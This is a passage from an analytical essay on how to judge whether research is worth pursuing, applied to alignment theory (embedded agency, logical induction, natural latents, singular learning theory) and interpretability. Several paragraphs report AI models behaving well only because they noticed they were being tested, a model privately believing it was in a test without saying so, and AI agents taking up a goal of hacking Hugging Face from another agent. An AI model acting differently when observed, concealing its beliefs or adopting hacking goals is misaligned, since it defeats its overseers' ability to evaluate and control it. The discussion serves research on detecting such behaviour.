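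Scientists often cannot tell which kind of adjustment they are making. In the 1840s astronomers explained the irregular motion of Uranus by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted place. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had made that prediction, explained the odd motion of Mercury in the same way, but astronomers searched for decades and found nothing. Both adjustments protected Newton's theory by adding a planet, and astronomers could tell which one was progressive only by searching.

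Lakatos accepted that a research programme can be judged only in hindsight. A degenerating programme can recover, as Chew's bootstrap later did, and he set no time limit for recovery. Feyerabend objected that if scientists are allowed to wait, they might as well wait a little longer, so the standard forbids nothing. Yet Lakatos also wanted research foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes. A funder who follows that advice must decide how long to wait for a recovery, and Lakatos gave no way to decide this.

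His scheme works better as an ongoing record of risk. By 1896 a funder could have seen that defenders of the vortex atom theory were adjusting it to fit atomic weights chemists had measured long before. That was a reason to give them less money, even though nobody had refuted the theory.

### Judging a theory by its features

A brand-new theory has no record. Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, therefore proposed signs that people can look for in the theory itself. One is a good analogy with something better understood, like the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. Fleisher sets out Whitt's tests for such an analogy:

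- Scientists already understand the familiar side of the comparison well.
- It is clear which features on one side correspond to which on the other.
- Some of the correspondences are still open, so that researchers can extend the analogy.

Another sign is that the theory suggests experiments. In the earlier *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, Whitt (1988) also gave credit to theories that sharpen their concepts, borrow useful ones from other fields or bring separate facts together.

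Vortex atoms do very well by these standards. Helmholtz had proved exact theorems about vortex rings, each element was supposed to match a particular knot or link, and nobody had yet listed the knots. A defender of Whitt could reply that a promising theory need not be true. Fleisher makes this point about analogies in general, arguing that they can lead to useful research even when the theory is false. Tait's tables of knots are an example, but they were a small result for thirty years of work.

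In Duerr and Fischer's "virtue-economic account", a competent and impartial judge weighs the benefits of pursuing a theory against the costs. The benefits are the virtues the theory can reasonably be expected to show after more work, such as accuracy, explanatory power, consistency, fertility and the ability to unify different phenomena. The costs are the time, money and mental effort the work requires, which tend to be lower if the theory is simple and familiar. The judge has no formula to follow, but has to give the virtues the same weights as in clear cases from the past.

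Other philosophers do use a formula. In the simplest version, the value of pursuing a theory is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. Suppose theory A has a 50% chance of a gain of 10 and costs 3, while theory B has a 5% chance of a gain of 200 and costs 4. Then A is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 and B is worth 0.05 × 200 − 4 = 6, so B is the better bet even though it is less likely to succeed. But if B's chance is really 2%, its value drops to 0 and A is the better bet. The ranking therefore depends on whether B's chance is 2% or 5%, and nobody can tell which for a new frame.

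Duerr and Fischer avoid false precision by relying on judgement. They accept that two competent judges can therefore rank the same theories differently without either making a mistake. Following their account will help a funder organise the discussion, but it may not lead to a decision.

Decisions are easiest when any answer would be valuable. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model, or ruled it out. Either result would also have been valuable in the first test of Bell's inequality.

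The cost of pursuing a theory and its chance of success can also change. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) argue that deep learning can justify pursuing an idea either by raising the expected gain or by cutting the cost. Faster computers had already done something similar for the bootstrap. A sensible decision to reject a theory can therefore become outdated even if nobody has improved the theory.

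### Criticism and circumstances

In *Sins of inquiry*, Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa (2022) start from what critics can object to. They treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms that researchers can break. Critics can fault scientists for neglecting an obligation or for doing something the norms prohibit. Virmajoki (2023) notes in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* that this also gives politicians, activists and the public a way to hold scientists to account.

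Openness to criticism is probably better for rejecting work than for choosing it. The criterion counts against alchemy, because alchemists wrote in code names and secret recipes that outsiders could not check. But Maxwell, Reynolds and others criticised vortex atoms clearly and in public for decades, and the theory still failed. Duerr and Fischer add that DiMarco and Khalifa do not explain how to weigh one fault against another, or choose between two projects that both have faults. Most proposals have some faults, so a funder would face that problem constantly.

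All these proposals assume that the same signs of promise matter at all times. King (2025) disagrees in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, citing particle physics. Physicists once preferred simple, general and beautiful theories of new particles. Since discovering the Higgs boson in 2012, they have found no clear sign of the particles those theories predicted, and a collider with much higher energy may not run until the mid-2070s. King argues that physicists are now right to work on "ugly" models, which are complicated, narrow and ad hoc, as long as they are either radically new or easy to test with existing machines.

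This explains well why researchers' standards change, but someone who lets circumstances set the standards can end up approving whatever researchers already do. Easy testing can also attract far too many people. In December 2015 two teams at the collider reported a slight excess of photon pairs at a particular energy. Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain the excess before it disappeared as the teams collected more data. Each paper was new or testable enough to defend on King's terms, but it is hard to believe that physics needed 500 of them. King doubts that a general account of pursuit-worthiness is possible and does not offer one.

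Virmajoki reaches a related conclusion, arguing that every criterion depends on a view of what might happen, and that people who use a criterion should say which future they are preparing for. For example, Šešelja and Straßer recommend developing alternatives to accepted theories so that scientists have something to turn to in a crisis. The money spent on those alternatives is wasted unless a crisis comes.

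### Eleven frames after ten years

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, historicists hold that a good theory of scientific rationality has to fit the history of science. We can make a rough test of this kind by asking what a well-informed person could have said about each frame ten years after it appeared:

- **Links:** Could people use it to connect facts that they had treated as separate?
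- **Parameters:** Did it remove free parameters, meaning numbers or rules that people had previously set by hand?
- **Questions:** Did it raise new questions that somebody could answer at the time?
- **Problem:** Had anyone used it to settle a problem that people outside the frame recognised?
- **Complement:** Could someone have named what it still lacked?

| Frame and year of judgement | Outcome | Links | Parameters | Questions | Problem | Complement |
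|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's astronomy, 1553 | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hamilton's mechanics, 1844 | Success | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boole's algebra, 1864 | Success | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Riemann's geometry, 1878 | Success | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Special relativity, 1915 | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turing's machine, 1946 | Success | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
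| Bell's theorem, 1974 | Success | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newton's alchemy, 1679 | Failure | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Vortex atoms, 1877 | Failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bootstrap, 1971 | Failure | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe theory, 1982 | Failure | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Alchemy was already ancient, so its ten years start in about 1669, when Newton took it up. Riemann gave his lecture in 1854, but it didn't appear in print until 1868.

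Some of the scores are debatable. Hamilton gets a "yes" for settling a problem because Jacobi used his methods in the late 1830s to find the shortest paths on an ellipsoid. Copernicus gets a "partly" because he settled the order of the planets only for people who accepted his system. Riemann also gets a "partly", because by 1878 mathematicians had shown that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other postulates, but they relied on other people's work as well as Riemann's. Riemann gets a "yes" for his complement because he had said that the explanation of the geometry of space would have to come from physics. Catastrophe theory gets a "partly" for its use in optics.

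Four of the five columns do not separate the successes from the failures. All four failures linked separate facts, as did six of the seven successes. Nearly every frame raised questions that people could answer. Only two of the successes removed free parameters, and so did vortex atoms, whose supporters could derive the permanence of atoms instead of assuming it. People could have named a complement for five of the seven successes and three of the four failures. A named complement may also not help. Hicks was right that the vortex theory needed better mathematics, but the theory was false and better mathematics could not have changed that.

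The exception is the column for settling a recognised problem, where four of the seven successes get a "yes" and none of the failures do. Vortex atoms match special relativity in every other column. This gives some support to Laudan and Lakatos, who judged theories by their records, over those who look for virtues in the theory itself. But settling a problem is already a result, if a small one, and none of the signs available before a frame had produced any results distinguished the successes from the failures.

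Even this exception could easily be luck. Four yeses can be distributed among eleven frames in 330 ways, and in 35 of those all four go to the seven successes. That would happen by chance about 11% of the time, and searching five columns makes it easier to find a pattern this good. If we count catastrophe theory's work in optics as a full "yes", the chance of a split at least as favourable to the successes rises to 35%. It is also hard to score these frames without being influenced by how they turned out.

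A funder who followed the rule and cut off every frame without a clear "yes" after ten years would have avoided all four failures, but would also have dropped Copernicus, Boole and Riemann. Tycho's system, which is not in the table, would have scored the same as Copernicus's in all five columns.

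## What the main frames of alignment theory have enabled so far

Much of alignment theory is an attempt to state problems precisely enough to solve. Researchers in agent foundations call this *deconfusion* and contrast it with applied work. The web page *Deconfusion* says they have strong intuitions that certain things should have formal definitions, but "this work hasn't succeeded yet because we are still very confused". The field is also small. *Theory*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, lists ten papers on agent foundations and ten on natural abstractions.

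Four frames have produced results that outsiders can check. Embedded agency, logical induction and natural abstractions have mostly given theorists things to prove. Singular learning theory has led to measurements of large neural networks and, in 2026, to a method for retraining one.

### Embedded agency

Theories of rational choice usually put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. The best-known ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, so no computer could run it, and none of the explanations it considers can include AIXI itself.

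Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term *embedded agency* for the more realistic case of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. Other agents can predict what it will do, and it can damage or rewrite itself. The question is what good reasoning and good decisions look like for such an agent.

Some of the clearest results concern programs that can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and five colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though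 each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate.

Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both FairBots cooperate, and they do.

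This FairBot might search forever. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and argued that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. In July 2026, Levine asked the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol to check a list of open problems, and the model found a gap in Critch's proof. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. How high the limit has to be is still an open problem.

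*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI's mathematics to agents that predict their own behaviour and their surroundings. Such an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, which could matter when copies of one AI system deal with each other. But theories in this tradition usually describe agents too demanding to build. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, a problem on which the institute says it knows of no earlier work. Embedded agency has let people work out how a few very simple programs will behave towards each other, but it has not yet given engineers a way to check an AI system in use.

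### Logical induction

An embedded agent has limited time to think, so it will be unsure about mathematics as well as about the world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved. For example, giving a 10% chance to some far-off digit of π being a 7 violates the theory, because the definition of π determines that digit.

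*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents represents 10% confidence in it. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

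For example, suppose the market charges 50 cents for "this digit of π is a 7", for each of many distant digits. As far as anyone can tell, only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader can start with $1 and bet a tenth of its money against each 7, learning each result before placing the next bet. At a price of 50 cents, it wins or loses exactly the amount it bets. If 10 of the first 100 digits are 7s, the dollar grows to 1.1⁹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about $1,850. After another hundred digits like these, the trader has about $3.4 million, and it could never have lost more than its first dollar. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay at 50 cents. They settle near 10 cents, where the bet makes nothing on average.

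*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the same reasoning covers any pattern a fast method can spot. If the prices don't reflect such a pattern, some trader can use the method to make money, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, gives each a budget, and sets prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and the algorithm rules that out.

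This was an achievement, because philosophers had worried for decades about how to describe sensible uncertainty about mathematics. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the standard applies only in the long run. A market could misprice the digits of π for the first billion days and still meet the standard, since a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. Ten years later, Levine suggests using logical induction when an agent has to guess what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything. That would help where FairBot runs out of time, but it is still only a suggestion.

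### Natural abstractions and natural latents

People can learn a lot about what an AI system believes from its choices. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with the example of an agent choosing between two treatments. Suppose treatment A works only for patients with a hidden trait and treatment B only for patients without it, and a tester controls how common the trait is. If the agent switches from B to A when 40% of patients have the trait, it must expect equal results at that point, so it must rate B two-thirds as effective in its own group as A is in the other (0.4 × 1 = 0.6 × ⅔). With enough tests of this kind, the tester can recover the whole causal model that the agent's choices imply. The theorem assumes that the agent performs well and that its choices don't affect the variables that determine its score.

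The recovered model might use concepts that mean nothing to the tester. John Wentworth's idea of *natural abstractions* is that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which this has to happen. A *latent* is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. It is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

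- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, one part of the data gives no further information about the other parts.
- **Redundancy:** each part of the data is enough on its own to work out the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Each large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and the chunks are otherwise independent.

Suppose 300 sensors report whether a switch is on or off, each is independently wrong 20% of the time, and they are divided into three batches of 100. The true position of the switch satisfies mediation, because errors in one batch are independent of errors in another. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because a majority vote within any one batch is wrong less than once in a billion. If the parts are single sensors instead of batches, mediation still holds but redundancy fails.

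The main result is that natural latents can be translated into one another. Suppose two AI systems make the same predictions about two batches of data. One uses a latent *M* that satisfies mediation, so the batches are independent given *M*. The other uses a latent *R* that satisfies redundancy, so either batch alone is enough to work out *R*, and the two answers must agree. Given *M*, the two answers are independent, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary. So *M* determines *R*. If both latents satisfy both conditions, each determines the other.

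Real data satisfy the conditions only approximately, so much of the current work is about how errors grow. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves one result by changing how it measures error, and leaves open which measure is right. Contributors to the forum LessWrong have also worked on a theorem that a latent involving some randomness can be replaced by one without any, if the error is allowed to grow by a constant factor. For data in two parts, they reduced that factor from 698 to less than 7, with proofs checked in Lean. At least one of them used the AI model Claude Fable.

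These improvements to the theorem don't show that the concepts people care about are natural latents. Redundancy is a demanding condition. Honesty may not satisfy it even approximately, because a short conversation usually doesn't reveal whether someone is honest. If so, an AI system could predict people's behaviour as well as we do while using concepts that don't correspond to ours, without contradicting the theorem. So far the frame has let people prove when two models must share a concept, but not test whether a large neural network shares one with us.

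### Singular learning theory

Two neural networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Levine gives the example of a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. Singular learning theory addresses which solution a learner will find when many fit the data. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a branch of Bayesian statistics and set it out in a 2009 book, years before anyone applied it to alignment.

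A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks,

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* · *ε*^*λ* · (log 1/*ε*)^(*m* − 1)

where *c* is a constant, *m* is a whole number, and *λ* is the *learning coefficient*. A low *λ* means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

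With two weights *a* and *b* and a loss of *a*² + *b*², the good settings form a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1. With a loss of *a*²*b*², every setting where *a* or *b* is zero has zero loss, so the good settings form a cross and *λ* is ½. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and *ε* is 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the possible settings and the cross about 5.6%. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* weights, *λ* is *d*/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

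Watanabe's formula gives the *free energy* of a region of weights around one solution:

*F*ₙ = *nL*ₙ + *λ* log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded remainder

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L*ₙ is the average loss at the solution. A Bayesian learner gives the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose solution A has an average loss of 0.30 and *λ* = 10, while solution B has an average loss of 0.29 and *λ* = 30. If we ignore the last two terms, A has the lower free energy after 10,000 examples (3,092 against 3,176), but B has the lower free energy after 40,000 (11,918 against 12,106). The learner switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one at about 20,000 examples. The switch is sudden because a region's probability is proportional to e^(−*F*ₙ). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies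 this idea to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but abruptly starts to get new examples right only much later.

The formula is exact for Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent picks solutions the same way.

### Measuring the learning coefficient

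Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds an algorithm for any polynomial loss in two variables, but language models have millions or billions of weights. For these, researchers use an estimate that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced. A sampling program starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps, each partly downhill and partly random, while an extra term pulls it back towards the start. Then

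estimated *λ* = *nβ* × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where *β* controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If many nearby settings work well, the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this estimate while training two small networks, one of them a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the language model's training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for what had changed. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which fragments of text tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases, and by step 17,000 it had built a known mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. So the estimate helped locate changes that the researchers could identify by other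 methods.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage, and did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. The coefficient fell in some stages, and they say no current theory of how networks develop explains this. They cite Thom, whose catastrophe theory described sudden changes in a similar way. But their method, unlike Zeeman's model of the dog, gives a number that could have failed to match anything.

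Timaeus, a research group behind much of this work, reported in 2024 that it had verified key predictions of the theory and extended its methods to models with billions of weights. Later checks raised doubts about what the methods measure. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler can produce "plausible but inaccurate results" without obvious signs of trouble.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the theory's measurements with a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, matches opening and closing brackets. They switched off each of its 144 parts in turn and recorded how much the predictions changed. In the fully trained model, ranking the parts by estimated learning coefficient gave a fairly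 similar order to ranking them by this change, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (perfect agreement would be 1). For brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, although they had not identified the mechanism there.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions and takes the sampler well beyond the trained solution it is supposed to measure. When they kept the weights in the region where predictions stay the same, nearly all of the estimate came from the ordinary curvature of the loss. At one setting they checked, typically only about 0.03% of the estimate came from anything else. Statisticians measured curvature long before singular learning theory existed, so the theory seems to add little to the measurement in the region where it should apply. They tested only one model on one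 artificial task, and Hoogland and colleagues did find stage boundaries in their other network that simple measures of curvature missed. But a sampler that moves too far from the trained solution might also explain that finding.

The estimates have therefore helped researchers notice that something changed during training, but have been much less useful for identifying what it was. Nobody has yet shown that they give warning of a change, and UK AISI lists as an open problem whether they can predict when a model will gain a capability or change in honesty.

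### Using the theory to retrain a model

A related method has already had a practical use. Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Reward models tend to favour long or heavily formatted answers, even wrong ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the method to reduce this bias in a reward model with 9 billion weights.

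For each of about 74,500 training examples, they estimated the example's *susceptibility*, which is how the model's errors on a benchmark would change if the example counted for more. To do this, they ran a sampler near the trained weights and looked at which errors rose and fell together. If the error on an example usually falls when the benchmark error rises, making that example count for more should raise the benchmark error. They then calculated how much every example should count to produce the changes they wanted, and trained the model again.

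| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer has more length or formatting | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the worse answer has more length or formatting | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The 14.2-point gain on the hard questions roughly matches the best published result from another method. The loss on the easy questions was partly deliberate, since the researchers had asked for a model that relied less on style. But they did not intend the 44-point drop in accuracy on easy questions about requests the model should answer rather than refuse. They traced most of that drop to a small group of training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. The new importance values also reduced the bias in smaller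 and larger models of the same family.

This counts as an affordance, and it arrived quickly. When Wang and Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning* (January 2026), they had tried it only on small networks and artificial tasks. However, the calculation doesn't use the learning coefficient or Watanabe's formula. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate how single examples affect a model. Singular learning theory contributed a proof that the estimates become accurate under certain conditions, and it motivated people to look at how a model behaves near its trained weights. A funder could credit the theory with the result, but the result is not evidence that Watanabe's formula describes how networks learn.

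### The analogy with Turing

Defenders of the more abstract frames often compare their work with Turing's. In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that computation is the same whatever a computer is made of, so people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors. If agency is similar, theorists can study it without experiments. Altair adds that the agents this work is about don't exist yet, and that current AI models don't show the kind of agency it studies.

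Logical induction is the closest parallel to Turing's 1936 paper. Both offered a definition and used it to settle a question that people outside the frame recognised. The parallel is weaker for agency, which has no comparable agreement between definitions. Church and Turing defined computation in very different ways, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations, which gave logicians a strong reason to think they had found the right concept.

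Theorists have no comparable agreement about agents. Levine sets out two mathematical accounts. In the first, an agent picks the actions with the best expected results. In the second, which comes from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its predictions come true. For example, a creature that predicts a body temperature of 37°C puts on a coat when it is cold. The two accounts overlap. Both kinds of agent value information as a means to something else, but the second also values it for its own sake, so they will sometimes act differently.

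One reader objects in a comment on Altair's essay that the comparison suffers from survivorship bias, since infinitely many short and elegant sets of rules describe nothing real. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another reader replies that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few conceptual successes, such as Einstein's thought experiments, were valuable enough to justify the approach.

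The number of useless structures matters less than it seems, because theorists don't choose among them at random. But the objection does show that elegance is weak evidence, as vortex atoms did. The reply that successes are valuable is correct, but it can't justify a particular frame without some estimate of that frame's chance of success.

AI has made the objection more pressing. Resolution, an organisation that researchers in this field founded in 2026, expects theory to make research easier to automate, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That may be true for choosing among claims already stated precisely. But in July 2026 Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. When AI models can produce and prove formal statements this quickly, theorists need a way to tell which ones describe anything real, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows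 from a definition of agency but not that the definition fits any agent.

Experiments can help with that, and Altair's reasons for doing without them have become weaker. Ji and colleagues learned from a real network that the usual sampler strays too far, which they would not have learned from any theorem about the learning coefficient. Agents are also easier to find now. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after getting it from another AI agent. Researchers could now test a definition of a goal by checking whether it correctly identifies what those agents were trying to do and when they began.

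## Should alignment theory be judged by its uses or by the understanding it gives?

A funder who judges alignment theory by its uses so far can defend little besides singular learning theory, but one who judges it by whether it clarifies its subject can also defend logical induction and natural latents. Those who favor judging research by its uses argue that researchers who get no feedback fool themselves, fields form around solved problems, time is short, and most progress comes in small steps. Those who favor judging it by the understanding it gives argue that nobody can foresee the largest payoffs, a line of research should be judged by whether it leads to better research, and hard problems need a central insight.

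Most of the evidence for the first argument comes from mechanistic interpretability, which is empirical work. Interpretability researchers have a network to examine and can often try a method on it the same day. People who prove theorems about ideal agents usually can't, so the evidence applies only indirectly to pure theory.

### Without feedback, researchers fool themselves

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. The paper's main case study is the sparse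 autoencoder, a technique the team worked on for much of 2024.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each list *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed entry, and almost all the *f*s are zero for any text. The team hoped that each entry would stand for one recognisable concept, so that anyone could read an activation by looking up its entries.

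At first the team measured progress by how closely the sum matched the original for a given number of entries, and they found designs that did better. But the match was never perfect, and they couldn't work out what a smaller error implied about what the technique could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits to having learned little in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried the autoencoders on tasks with a right answer. They had predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model that show whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Nanda says they help when researchers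 don't know what is going on, but do worse than much simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. After these results, the team cut back its work on autoencoders.

This is good evidence that capable researchers can lose months without noticing. The team did have feedback during those months, because they could see the error falling, but it misled them because the error didn't track anything they wanted. The lesson is therefore more about choosing a test than about having one. Theorists face the same risk, because they can have a computer check a theorem about natural latents and still not know whether large networks contain them.

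### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team's remedy is the *proxy task*, an objective test whose result should track progress towards a larger goal. Researchers first name the larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. Then they look for a task on today's models where success would make them believe they had moved closer to that goal. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

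Nanda and colleagues' favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but they doubt that it did.

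Researchers can also start from curiosity, in which case the team advises exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally change approach, or extend the time once.

A proxy task can test whether researchers understand a model, as well as whether they can control it. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. In simpler cases, testing a prediction is enough. If a single direction in a model's activations is responsible for its refusals, removing that direction should stop it refusing, and experiments confirm that it does.

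Some theorists could meet this standard. For example, someone could use Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to predict a concept that two separately trained networks share, and then look for it. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked. The retraining of a reward model in 2026 is probably the closest anyone has come to that.

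Agent foundations is harder to fit in, because much of it concerns agents that nobody has built. When the only available proxies are very poor, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting until models improve. That is sensible for an experimenter with other things to do, but a theorist who expects little time between the first suitable models and the first dangerous ones would consider waiting a mistake.

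### Does the metric displace the understanding?

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the DeepMind approach combines the disadvantages of two better ones. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work that other researchers avoid, and the DeepMind approach then judges both groups by the same results. On this view, work survives if it beats simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from it, and people eventually recognise progress only when "the metric moved".

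The critic's example is a technique from Anthropic, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a description in ordinary English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but it doesn't directly reward a description for being true. The critic objects that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the first copy might describe thoughts the model never had.

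The critic concludes that the technique fails both as science and as a safety tool. The second half of that is too strong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. They confirmed the cases by other methods. AI agents equipped with it also beat the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The complaint about science seems right to me as far as it goes, 

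because a description can be right often enough to be useful while nobody knows what makes it right.

The DeepMind team's favourite example also partly supports the critic. Nanda and colleagues themselves say that Lindsey's team follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues reply that this team is unusually good at exploring and that most researchers need stricter limits. They may be right, but this leaves stronger evidence for using tests to check a finding than for using them to decide what to look for.

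### Did DeepMind give up too early?

Full reverse-engineering looked out of reach partly because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers learn little by studying neurons one at a time. They developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its own evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found what became a standard example, an image network that seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network reads that combination, and knows of no second published example of the right kind. Cammarata also retrained the network, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training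 data. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but 99–100% of those in the new version are easy to interpret.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a language model with 35 billion weights. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron they studied does, and checked the descriptions in three ways:

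- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing the neuron with a simulation based on the description undid 73% of the damage that removing it caused, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- Text written from the description made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

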